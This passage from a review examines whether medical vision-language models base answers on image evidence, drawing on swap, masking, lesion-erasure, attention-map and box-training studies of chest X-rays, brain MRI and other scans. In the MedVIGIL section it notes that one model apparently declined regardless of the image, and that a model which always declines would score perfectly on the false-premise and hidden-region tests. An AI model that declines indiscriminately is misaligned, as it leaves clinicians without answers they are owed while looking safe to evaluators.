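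This imaginary model might use every X-ray but interpret it poorly and lean towards "yes". Or it might read one X-ray in five perfectly and guess the rest, answering "yes" seven times out of eight. The swaps can't distinguish between these explanations. They show how well the answers follow the label, which is a stricter test than accuracy on a lopsided set of questions, but not why they fail to follow it.

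This tendency also depends on the finding. The four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For atelectasis, in which part of the lung has collapsed, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. Those three apparently have a usual answer for atelectasis that the X-ray rarely changes.

Even an answer that changes correctly may not depend on the finding. The replacement image comes from another patient, who may have different medical devices or other diseases. A model could learn that patients with a breathing tube often have a certain finding, and base its answer on the tube instead. In a repeat analysis limited to swaps that kept the same type of X-ray view, the premium stayed positive for all four systems, at 16.1 to 33.5 points, but the other differences between patients remained.

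### A text-only model's score depends on the questions

MedGemma-27B-text got 55.3% of all the questions right without an image, more than LLaVA-Med and Mistral got with one. It answered "yes" to almost every question about a finding. This helped it on the 452 X-rays with a marked finding, where "yes" is always the correct answer. It got 91.8% of those questions right, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B. On the 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, it got only 46.4% right.

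Lotfinia and colleagues measured what the image adds by comparing the systems on 1,976 questions that can't be answered reliably without it. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on "yes" questions and "no" questions, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4%, which was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's 53.0%. Qwen3-VL beat the text-only model by 7.7 points, and MedGemma-1.5-4B beat it by 4.6. These models do use the image, but it gives them only a small advantage.

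Models in a text-only control can also use clues unrelated to medicine. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning a benchmark's name significantly raised the models' accuracy, probably because they had learned the benchmark's patterns from public copies.

Testing the same model with and without its image has a different weakness, because the score without an X-ray can depend on the model's default answer and the mix of questions. When the three multimodal models that use the image were given noise or the cat photograph, they answered "no" to every question about a finding that they didn't decline to answer. Gemma often replied "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". The models kept 25% to 41% of their right answers, all on questions whose correct answer was "no". With no image at all, Qwen3-VL answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions and kept 64.3% of its right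 answers.

### Blacking out the marked finding

Masking tests a narrower claim than swapping does, that a right answer depends on the location of the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's box on the 452 marked X-rays and counted how many right answers changed from "yes" to "no". Because any black rectangle might affect a model's answer, they also blacked out an equal area elsewhere. One version put this area in a far corner, and the other put it in a matching position, usually the box's mirror image on the other side of the chest.

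| System | Finding masked | Corner masked | Matching position masked | Excess over matching position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 18.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% | 4.0 points |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.5 points |

The first three numeric columns give the share of correct answers that changed. The excess for Gemma differs slightly from a simple subtraction because it covers only the questions answered in both conditions.

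Covering the finding changed more answers than covering something else, so the marked region does affect these systems' answers. But at least two thirds of their correct answers stayed correct when it was covered. For Qwen3-VL, most of the effect probably came from the black rectangle itself, since a rectangle in the matching position away from the finding changed almost as many answers.

An answer that stays the same after the finding is masked doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. RAD-DINO receives only the image, so it can't be answering from the wording of the question, and it followed the label better than any other system in the swap test. Yet masking the finding changed only 6.3% of its correct answers, so it must be using evidence outside the masked box.

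Some of that evidence may be legitimate. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologist had drawn more than one box for the same finding, but the mask covered only one of them. Two radiologists later checked 120 of the boxes. One said that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other said only 47. The mask can also reveal the answer, because a rectangle that hides an enlarged heart has to be about as wide as the heart. This may help explain why Qwen3-VL changed only 3% of its right answers about enlarged hearts, though MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 35%.

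Masking can also make a model seem to rely on a region more than it does. A black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray, and a model may answer "no" because the image looks damaged. The equal-sized mask is meant to measure this effect, but it sometimes covers relevant tissue. Pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, usually affects both sides, so a mirrored mask covers some of the same finding in the other lung. For oedema, the mirrored mask changed 33% to 58% of the multimodal models' correct answers. Subtracting those changes as if they came only from the image looking damaged makes the models seem to depend on the finding less than they do.

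### Radiologists with the same masks

Three radiologists took the same test and were told to use the rest of the image when a rectangle hid the part they needed. On the 100 X-rays with a finding in a balanced set, masking changed 38.4% of one radiologist's right answers and 13.3% of another's. The three multimodal models that use the image fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. Changing 100% of right answers is therefore the wrong target, because a good reader can often infer what is behind the rectangle.

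The radiologists depended more on the box when it was more accurate. Where one of them had rated the box as accurate, masking changed 62.2% of that radiologist's answers and 24.4% of the other's. It changed between 18.9% and 35.9% of the models' answers.

The difference between the radiologists and the systems was clearer when nothing was hidden. On all 200 X-rays in the balanced set, half with the finding and half without, the two radiologists got 86.0% and 82.0% right, while the eight systems got between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that use the image fell behind mainly on X-rays without the finding, where they wrongly answered "yes" 40% to 49% of the time. The radiologists had sharper images, though, at 512 by 512 pixels rather than the systems' 224 by 224.

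A comparison can be badly misleading when every X-ray shows the finding, as in a second set of 80. The researchers had chosen many of these X-rays because models got them wrong. The three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it answers "yes" to everything.

A model's high confidence in an answer doesn't show that the answer depends on the finding. Qwen3-VL's confidence averaged 82% for correct answers that changed when the finding was masked and 94% for those that didn't. A doctor who trusted only its most confident answers would tend to select ones that stay the same when the finding is masked.

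### When the right response is to decline

Lotfinia and colleagues asked for "yes" or "no" even when a rectangle covered the finding. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives models five options per question, including a safe response that radiologists wrote for that question. The safe response might be to point out a mistake in the question or to say that the image doesn't show enough. The test has 300 cases from public collections of medical images.

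In one part, Jiang and colleagues left the image intact but put a false premise in the question. For example, the question might ask how large a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) is when the X-ray shows none. A model that picks a size has relied on the question's premise instead of the image, which they call a silent failure. In another part, they greyed out the region needed for the answer, so the safe option became the right one. They also greyed out everything except that region.

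| | Silent failures on false premises | Right with the region hidden | Right with only the region visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 5.8% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.0% | 41.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.3% | 13.5% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8% | 49.0% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.7% | 39.1% | 12.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used the region well when it was visible but rarely declined to answer when the region was hidden. GPT-5.4-nano did better with the region hidden than with only the region visible, as would happen if it often chose the safe option of declining regardless of the image. A model that always declined would get full marks on both the false-premise and hidden-region tests.

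The overall score combines ordinary accuracy, safety on false premises and use of the image region, so that one bad result pulls down the total. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 16 models, with 69.2 out of 100. The human comparison comes from only one radiologist, who scored 83.3. Results on false premises were worse for urgent findings that a doctor must not miss, where Opus 4.7 failed 28.4% of the time.

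The option to decline also changes what a test without images measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.9% of the ordinary questions right with the image and 9.1% without it. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so without the image the model presumably chose the safe response most of the time. The leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept most of their accuracy without images, but the benchmarks used rarely offer such an option.

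### Erasing the lesion in tests of frontier models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed models, but a later experiment covers the current generation and avoids the black rectangles. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software that replaces a lesion with plausible tissue. They edited 219 images with a lesion, drawn from colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. For each image, they also made a control edit, in which the same software filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

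The main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG). A model "denies" a lesion if it reports the finding as absent or refers the case without deciding.

ESG = share of lesions denied after erasure − share of lesions denied after the control edit

A model scores 0 points if it always gives the same answer or if it answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. A model that depended entirely on the lesion would score 100.

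The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late October and November 2026.

| Model | Right on images with the lesion | Still reported the finding after erasure | Reported a finding on unedited images without one | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 38.4 |
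| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 34.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 34.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 32.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 32.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 30.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 26.9 |

These models differ by less than six points in accuracy, but by about 20 points after erasure. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate on images with a lesion, yet it still reported the finding on well over half of the images after the lesion was erased.

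The wording of the question can't explain this by itself. Given a plain grey image with the same question, no model reported the finding, and every model asked for a better image. This is a large change from the earlier models studied by Asadi and colleagues, which described images they had not been given. Newer models may be better at noticing that an image is missing or blank, but the test also made this easy, because its instructions listed asking for a better image as a possible reply.

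So these models report a finding only when given a medical image of the right kind, but the image often doesn't have to show the lesion. They may rely on the surroundings, such as a surgical instrument in a colonoscopy frame, which could suggest a polyp. That would be a mixture of the routes to a diagnosis, because the image would affect the answer through what usually accompanies a lesion rather than the lesion itself. A test that removes the whole image would not detect this.

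Another possibility is that the erasure failed and the models were right to report the finding. Gurram and colleagues had a radiologist and a gastroenterologist examine 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited. The specialists still saw the finding in 16 of them. For instance, a tumour can distort nearby tissue, and that distortion remains after the tumour is erased. On these 16 images, the models reported the finding 64.6% of the time.

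On the 20 images that the specialists accepted as free of the finding, the models still reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Leftover signs of the lesion therefore explain some of the reports but probably not most of them. The 43.3% rate is the most informative figure in the study, but it comes from a small sample, and one specialist judged each type of image.

The question also affected the answers. After the researchers erased a polyp, the models reported a finding 26.9% of the time when asked about a polyp and 52.4% of the time when asked about any abnormality. Some of the findings reported in response to the more general question could be correct, because the image may show another abnormality.

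Unedited images are a useful check because models won't be shown erased lesions in clinical practice. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair from the same patient, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. They scored each model by the percentage of polyp-free frames on which it said there was no polyp, minus the percentage of polyp frames on which it said the same. Gemini 4 Argon scored 46.6 points, Claude Opus 5.5 44.7 and GPT-6 Astra 32.0. Editing artefacts can't explain why these scores are so far below 100, but here poor perception can, since the models also missed about a third of the polyps.

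The same three models were also tested on 600 unedited chest X-rays, half of them showing a pneumothorax. The score was the percentage of pneumothoraces found plus the percentage of clear X-rays correctly identified, minus 100. SSP is the same kind of score calculated on replacement X-rays, so this is the closest result to a swap test on frontier models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 46.0 points, GPT-6 Astra 37.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 20.7. In the swap test, the three multimodal models that use the image had SSPs of 22.7 to 30.9 points across many findings. One finding isn't enough to rank the models, but the problem seems to persist in current frontier models.

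### Short answers and staged dialogues

Nearly all of these results come from short answers. Lotfinia and colleagues asked for one word, and Jiang and colleagues for one letter with no chain of thought. None of the systems had to mark and describe a region in separate turns before giving a diagnosis, so the results can't show whether a staged dialogue would make the diagnosis depend more on the image.

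Step-by-step dialogue could make a diagnosis either more or less responsive to changes in the image. A model that has to draw a box around a lesion and describe it might detect that the lesion is gone and drop the diagnosis. But the usual opening question asks where the abnormal regions are. If nothing is abnormal, that question contains a false premise, and the models in *MedVIGIL* often accepted false premises.

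More reasoning alone doesn't seem to stop models from reporting lesions that have been erased from the image. Gurram and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra under several conditions, including the highest reasoning setting, a warning to be careful and a set of solved examples. In every condition, the models reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of the erased lesions. When given an open request instead of a yes-or-no question, the models reported the finding 30.6 to 36.1 percentage points more often on the original images than on the erased ones, but this test covered only 36 cases. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, made controlled changes to text and images to test models' written explanations of chest X-rays.

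The same method would work on a retinal dialogue. A researcher could erase the haemorrhages from a photograph, make a control edit elsewhere, and run the whole conversation on both versions. If the model still drew a box where the haemorrhages had been and described them, it would be failing to ground its findings in the image. If the description changed but the grade stayed at "moderate", the model would be failing to base its diagnosis on its findings, unless other lesions in the eye justified that grade.

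## Do the marked regions shape the written findings?

In a staged dialogue, the model still has the whole image when it writes the description, so it could work from a general impression of the eye or brain and never use the marked region. Readers will still assume that the description is about that region.

Le-Duc and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on this question. They trained models on S-Chain, their dataset of brain scans, then measured the effect of supplying, shuffling or removing the boxes that mark regions.

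### From box to diagnosis in one sequence

S-Chain uses MRI scans from OASIS, a public collection covering people with and without dementia. Three doctors chose about 12,000 slices from 64 patients and drew boxes around areas that change in Alzheimer's disease, such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They wrote short notes on what they saw and graded the shrinkage on standard scales. The last label for each slice is no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia. The dataset includes only annotations that at least two of the doctors agreed on.

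The doctors drew each box before they wrote the note about it. Other datasets only look as if they were made in that order. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a language model to insert boxes into existing reasoning, just before the sentence about each region, without changing the wording. These boxes can't have influenced the sentences, which were already written.

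Le-Duc and colleagues trained models to write the box coordinates, description, grade and diagnosis as one long answer to a single question about the disease. This makes it a chain of thought in stages, not a conversation. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the doctors' text, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *V*, *Q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Each token adds a penalty, which is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. No part of the formula measures whether the description fits the box. If a model can predict the doctors' description from the image *V* alone, ignoring the coordinates doesn't increase its penalty. The formula also treats coordinates as ordinary text, so a box that is two pixels off can add as large a penalty as one on the wrong side of the brain.

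### Better diagnoses, misplaced boxes

Le-Duc and colleagues found that every model they compared did better when trained on all four stages than when trained on the diagnosis alone. ExGra-Med, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 49.4% to 60.4%. MedGemma gained 13.5 points and LLaVA-Med gained 8.9. The general models gained less, with 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.9 for InternVL2.5. Qwen2.5-VL also trained for twice as long on the four stages as on the diagnosis alone.

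ExGra-Med's boxes were poor, though, with a mean IoU of 25.3%, which was still better than FundusExpert's lesion boxes. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of 25% when one is shifted sideways by 60% of its width. A model could also get the same average by placing a third of its boxes well and missing the region completely with the rest.

Even 25% may overstate how well the model uses the image. Brains sit in much the same position in every scan, so a model that always drew a typical box would get some overlap without using the image at all. Le-Duc and colleagues don't report a score for such a box. On other medical images, *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) found that six vision-language models and a separate detector had mean IoUs of 0.05 to 0.24, which was no better, or barely better, than a box fixed in the centre of the image.

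One comparison suggests that much of the accuracy gain didn't depend on accurate boxes. Le-Duc and colleagues also trained models on chains written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which received the image and the correct diagnosis and had to supply the boxes and reasoning. These chains could be badly wrong. For one slice on which the doctors noted no shrinkage, GPT-4.1 described a lesion pressing on the surrounding brain. After ExGra-Med was trained on GPT-4.1's chains, its boxes barely overlapped with the doctors' boxes (mean IoU 4.3%).

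Yet models trained on chains with almost useless boxes were only 4 to 5 points less accurate at diagnosis than models trained on the doctors' chains. If the gap is the same for ExGra-Med, those chains raised its accuracy to about 56%, which is more than half of the 11-point gain.

Training on the doctors' chains also brought ExGra-Med's descriptions closer to the doctors' wording. Its BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, was 77.7 after training on the doctors' chains and 73.7 after training on GPT-4.1's. This is weak evidence of grounding, because a model trained on the doctors' notes will pick up their phrases. Descriptions with opposite meanings can also share most of their words, as "widening of the temporal horn" and "no widening of the temporal horn" do.

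The test set is another reason for caution, because its 1,542 slices come from only nine patients, an average of 171 each. ExGra-Med's 11-point gain amounts to about 170 slices. Neighbouring slices of one brain look alike, so a model may get most of a patient's slices right or wrong together. A change of diagnosis in one or two patients could therefore account for much of the gain. All five models improved, which makes pure chance less likely, but they were all tested on the same nine patients.

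### Shuffled and missing boxes

Le-Duc and colleagues tested what the boxes contribute by retraining ExGra-Med with each image's boxes replaced by those of another image, while keeping the descriptions, grades and diagnoses correct. They also trained a version without boxes.

| Training text for ExGra-Med | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct boxes, descriptions, grades and diagnosis | 60.4% |
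| Shuffled boxes, with the rest unchanged | 55.4% |
| Diagnosis only | 49.4% |
| No boxes, with the rest unchanged | 44.4% |

Shuffling the boxes lowered performance by 5 points, which supports Le-Duc and colleagues' conclusion that accurate boxes are critical. But removing the boxes lowered it by another 11 points, so having some box in the text mattered more than having the right one.

That is odd if the boxes work by directing the model to the evidence. A model trained on shuffled boxes learns that the coordinates carry little information about the image, so it has to get its description from somewhere else. It still beat the model trained on the diagnosis alone by 6 points.

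Shuffled boxes may still carry some information, because a box from another patient's scan could land near the hippocampus and the model could learn from it where changes usually occur. The extra tokens may also give the model more computation before it starts the description. Neither possibility explains why descriptions without boxes did worse than no descriptions. With nine test patients and apparently one training run per version, some of these differences may be noise.

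Shuffling the training data also doesn't show what a trained model does with a box. To test that, someone would have to give a model trained on correct boxes a moved box at test time and read the sentence it writes next. If the box moved from a shrunken hippocampus to a healthy part of the same slice, the description should change if it depends on the box rather than on a general impression of the brain. Le-Duc and colleagues introduce their shuffling experiment as a test of how boxes affect the descriptions, but they report only the accuracy and F1 score of the diagnoses.

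### Supplying the correct box

They did supply correct information at test time, in increasing amounts.

| What ExGra-Med received | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image and question | 60.4% |
| Correct boxes as coordinates in the text | about 62% |
| Correct boxes drawn on the image | 73% |
| Correct boxes and the doctors' descriptions | 99% |

Correct coordinates added only about 2 points. The model's own boxes were mostly misplaced, so correct ones should have helped a lot if the descriptions depended on them. This is the paper's best evidence that the descriptions mostly didn't depend on the boxes. Le-Duc and colleagues also observe that the models often mention anatomical terms but make little use of the coordinates.

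For comparison, adding general medical passages to ExGra-Med's training and test prompts raised its accuracy by 4.4 points, to 64.8%. The researchers retrieved these passages with keywords such as disease names and used the same pool for every image, so the passages contained nothing about the individual brain. Adding them lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 2.7 points. Accuracy on this test can evidently change by a few points without any new information about the image.

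Drawing the box on the image worked much better than giving its coordinates as text. The model has to convert coordinates into a position among its visual tokens. A drawn outline changes the pixels, so the visual tokens near the region already include the mark.

The 11-point difference is hard to explain by the size of the correct box. Size might hint at the diagnosis, for instance if wider gaps in the brain need bigger boxes, but the coordinates contain the same hint. Drawing a wrong box on the image would be a useful control, because any outline might change how the model behaves. The improvement also depends on someone other than the model finding the region, as with the boxes that Wu and colleagues supplied on SLAKE.

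At least one model does use coordinates written in its prompt. In *Synergistic Perception-Reasoning Governance*, Hao (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B performed worse with random boxes than with correct ones on every benchmark tested, which would not happen if the model ignored the coordinates. Qwen3-VL is newer than ExGra-Med and was probably trained far more on coordinates, so the weak link between regions and findings in S-Chain may be specific to ExGra-Med rather than a general problem with boxes given as text. However, Hao measured the effect on performance, not on what the model wrote about the region.

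Another option is to build the link into the model. In *Look Before You Reason* (2026), which deals with everyday images, the model writes the coordinates of a box, and a program uses them to find the visual tokens inside it. The program multiplies some of those tokens' stored internal values by a constant, so everything the model writes afterwards draws on altered visual information. If the box is unreadable, the model continues without this change. A readable box therefore always affects the computation, but it may be in the wrong place, and the next sentence may not describe what it contains.

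A description should also sometimes go beyond the marked region. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* reports that accuracy on closed questions was 0.9 to 18.0 points lower with images cropped to the correct region than with full images, probably because the crop removed useful context. For example, a doctor judging whether one hippocampus has shrunk will also look at the other.

### What the 99% means

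ExGra-Med diagnosed 99% of the slices correctly when the prompt included the doctors' boxes and descriptions. Le-Duc and colleagues conclude that the diagnosis is almost trivial once the reasoning is accurate and faithful.

The result shows that the doctors' text contains enough information to name the diagnosis, and that the model can use it. But the doctors had looked at the scan, so the result doesn't show where the model's own descriptions come from. The model may still be unable to write such descriptions itself.

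*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) distinguishes sufficient reasoning, which contains enough information to derive the answer, from causally consistent reasoning, which affects the answer. The 99% result shows that the doctors' notes are sufficient, and the jump from 62% suggests that supplied text affects the diagnosis. But neither property requires the model to base its written findings on the image.

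If anything, the result suggests that ExGra-Med often describes a region incorrectly even when it is given the correct box. Suppose a good description leads to the right diagnosis 99% of the time and a bad one never does. To reach 62% accuracy overall with the correct boxes, the model would need good descriptions for about 63% of the slices. If a bad description still led to the right diagnosis 30% of the time, through luck or because the model also used the image directly, that share would fall to (0.62 − 0.30)/(0.99 − 0.30), or about 46%.

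### Whether the descriptions already contain the diagnosis

A less flattering explanation for the 99% is that the descriptions may nearly restate the diagnosis. The doctors wrote them to justify a grade, and the grading scales are lists of visual signs. On the Scheltens scale for the inner temporal lobe, grade 1 means that the choroid fissure, a narrow gap beside the hippocampus, is mildly widened. Grade 2 adds slight enlargement of a nearby fluid-filled space and some loss of hippocampal volume.

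One of the doctors' notes reports no shrinkage and no enlargement of that space, only "widening of choroid fissure". Anyone who knows the scale can read this as grade 1 without seeing the scan, so the model only has to learn which grades go with which diagnosis.

A short note on one slice shouldn't predict the diagnosis almost perfectly. Some link is expected, because an accurate description of a badly shrunken brain will make a dementia diagnosis more likely. But doctors diagnose dementia mainly from a person's memory, thinking and daily life, and Le-Duc and colleagues note in their guidelines that the cut-off for an abnormal grade varies with age and education.

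The diagnoses may have come partly from the same visual signs. OASIS labels whole scans, but some patients in S-Chain have slices with different diagnoses, so someone apparently labeled individual slices. If the doctors based those labels on the grades, the 99% would be partly circular. It would also be inflated if they knew the patient's diagnosis when they wrote the notes, as with GPT-4o's descriptions in FundusGen. Le-Duc and colleagues don't report whether the doctors knew.

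If a text-only control, in which the model sees the notes but not the scan, also scored about 99%, the notes alone would be enough to predict the label. Using notes from doctors who didn't know the diagnosis would show how much of the diagnostic information in the notes comes from the image.

### Pulling the description towards the region

Le-Duc and colleagues also tried to strengthen the link directly, with two extra terms in the training loss. For the first, they average the model's internal values over the words of the description to get a single list of numbers, *c*. They then compare *c* with each visual token *v* using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The penalty is

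max(0, *m* + average cos(*c*, *v*) outside the box − average cos(*c*, *v*) inside the box)

where *m* is the margin by which the inside should win. If *m* is 0.2 and the average similarity is 0.5 inside the box and 0.4 outside, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. It disappears once the gap reaches 0.2.

The other term pulls together the descriptions of slices with the same diagnosis and pushes apart those with different ones. With both terms and some additional training, ExGra-Med's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5%, or about 32 more correct slices. Le-Duc and colleagues call the gain modest.

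The improvement in diagnosis is also hard to attribute to the boxes, because separating the descriptions by disease could produce it alone. That separation also encourages the description to reflect the diagnosis whether or not the region supports it. Nobody has reported the effect of the box term by itself. Even a perfect score on that term would mean only that the model's internal values for the words resemble those for the region. The model might still write the same words if the region were healthy.

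Later work has used S-Chain to test localisation. *MedSIGHT* (2026), for example, uses it to compare models by the mean IoU of their boxes. But *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that being able to match a phrase to a place in the image doesn't show that the model wrote the phrase because of what is there.

### Attention maps as evidence

Researchers often try to show this dependence with a heatmap of the parts of the image the model weighted most. Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Step-CoT*, use such heatmaps to support staged reasoning about chest X-rays. Their dataset has seven questions for each of 10,068 X-rays, starting with whether the lungs look abnormal, then the pattern, location and shape of the abnormality, and then the diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 extracted the answers and reasoning from radiologists' reports, and a physician reviewed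 them.

The main model chooses from a list of answers at each step instead of writing free text. It got 78.3% of the diagnoses right. Since 1,019 of the 1,518 test X-rays are normal, always answering "normal" would score 67.1%.

Fan and colleagues show seven attention maps, one for each step. The early maps spread over much of the chest, and the later ones concentrate on the lesion. The researchers describe this pattern as "direct, interpretable evidence" that the model reasons from the image in several steps.

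The maps are weak evidence that the marked regions shape the written findings. Fan and colleagues don't explain how they computed them, and the attention in their equations connects the steps with each other and with a shared memory, not with parts of the X-ray. The model uses the same set of image features at every step. It can weight those features differently for each question, which might produce different maps, but it doesn't get a more detailed view of the lesion at later steps.

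Attention has a more general limitation. When a vision-language model writes a word, it combines information from the visual tokens roughly as

visual contribution = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃ + …

where each *a* is an attention weight and each *v* is the information that the model takes from that token. A map shows only the weights. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compared pairs of answers about liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI in which one was right and the other wrong. The attention maps were nearly the same, so the difference probably lay in the information and not in where the model directed its attention. A map centred on the lesion could therefore accompany a correct finding or an invented one.

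Attention may still provide some evidence of grounding. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured how much of the models' attention fell inside radiologists' boxes for 200 questions about chest X-rays. Less of it fell inside the boxes when rewording the question changed the answer. The paper calls this overlap an imperfect proxy for grounding, since a correlation can't show that attention to the boxed region produced the answer.

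*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared attention with the effect of changing the image. In all the general medical models it tested, the heatmaps overlapped with the correct regions no more than random controls did. In the MedGemma models and Qwen3-VL, areas with more attention tended to affect the answer less. A specialist chest X-ray model depended on the marked regions in one dataset but not in another.

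### Testing the maps where the region matters

A map that misses the radiologist's box may still be correct, because the model may have used something else. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* by first finding cases in which the model's answer demonstrably depended on the box.

The study started with 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" Each was about an X-ray on which experts had drawn a box around the finding, so the right answer was always "yes". For each of six models, the study kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and gave the same answer when the editor changed everything outside the box.

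Across the six models and three datasets, only about 10% of correct answers met the conditions, whether the models answered directly or reasoned step by step. The table gives the rates for the dataset where they were highest.

| Model | Direct answering | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 34% | 34% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9% | 9% |
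| Gemma-3-12B | 9% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4% | 5% |

Gemma-3-4B got 85% of these questions right when answering directly, the most of any model, but almost none of its correct answers depended on the box. It may say "yes" a lot. The medical models' correct answers depended on the box much more often, so training on medical images seems to tie answers more closely to the marked region. Writing out the reasoning helped one model, hurt two and made little difference to the others.

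The 10% is a minimum because the editor may leave traces of the finding or the evidence may extend beyond the box, as in the erasure and masking tests. Xiong and colleagues mention the width of the heart relative to the chest, which no single box captures well. Even so, the figure makes it risky to assume that a correct answer came from the region an expert would mark.

On the cases that passed, the researchers tested 11 ways of finding the evidence behind an answer. For direct answers, they measured the mean IoU between the regions each method found and the experts' boxes.

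| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the best single part of the model | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Attention weighted by its effect on the output | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Asking the model for the coordinates | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| Asking the model to name the region, then outlining it with a separate tool | 37.6% | 8.3% | 21.8% |
| Blacking out named parts of the anatomy | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

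The weighted attention in effect highlighted nearly everything, covering 99.9% of the experts' region on ImaGenome and 100% in the other datasets. Its IoU on ImaGenome still looks respectable because, when a box contains the whole correct region, the IoU is the area of that region divided by the area of the box. The method therefore scores well wherever the correct regions are large.

The result on coordinates is the most relevant to staged dialogues. Even when an answer depended on the marked region, the box the model gave as its evidence barely overlapped with that region. Some of this mismatch comes from trouble with coordinates, since the models did much better when they named the region. They also hadn't trained on staged dialogues, and they gave the box after the answer. Still, the result shows that the box a model writes can be quite different from the part of the image it uses, in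 either direction, so a bad box doesn't prove that the model overlooked the lesion.

The method in the last row, which Xiong and colleagues call MedFocus, blacks out one part of the chest at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, and measures how much less likely the model's original words become. It has an advantage on ImaGenome because the 11 parts it uses come from that dataset. For small lesions, it tends to pick an entire lung. Blacking out the chosen part lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 for an equally large area elsewhere, so the model's answers do depend on the parts MedFocus picks.

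It also provides a way to test the written findings word by word. If blacking out the left shoulder makes "screw" much less likely, the model probably used that part of the image to write the word. In one example, four models correctly reported that an X-ray showed hardware for fixing a bone. The two MedGemma models described metal in the left shoulder, where the experts had marked it. Gemma-3-4B supported the same correct answer with a finding in the wrong place, a thin white line running from the breastbone towards the ribs.

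Xiong and colleagues report that their method found at least one relevant part of the anatomy more often when models reasoned step by step, and suggest that reasoning makes models engage more with the anatomy. However, the method adds up the drops in log-probability across all the words in an answer and ignores any rises. A longer answer has more words that can each add a small drop, so it will pass a fixed threshold more easily even if no single word depends much on the image.

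The word-by-word scores have the opposite weakness. The researchers black out part of the image but keep the text the model has already written, so after "metallic density", the word "screw" may stay likely even with the shoulder hidden. A better test for a staged dialogue would hide the marked region, leave the box in the text, and have the model write the description again from the start. If it described the same lesion, the description would have come from the text or from elsewhere in the image.

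## Does the diagnosis follow from the written findings?

A diagnosis can match the written findings without having come from them. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) gave four models mammograms and asked for a BI-RADS category, the number from 0 to 6 that radiologists use to sum up a breast image. The models chose a category first, then explained it in one sentence. The explanation usually supported the chosen category, yet both were wrong in 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Because the category came first, its agreement with the explanation isn't evidence that the model based the category on the findings in that explanation.

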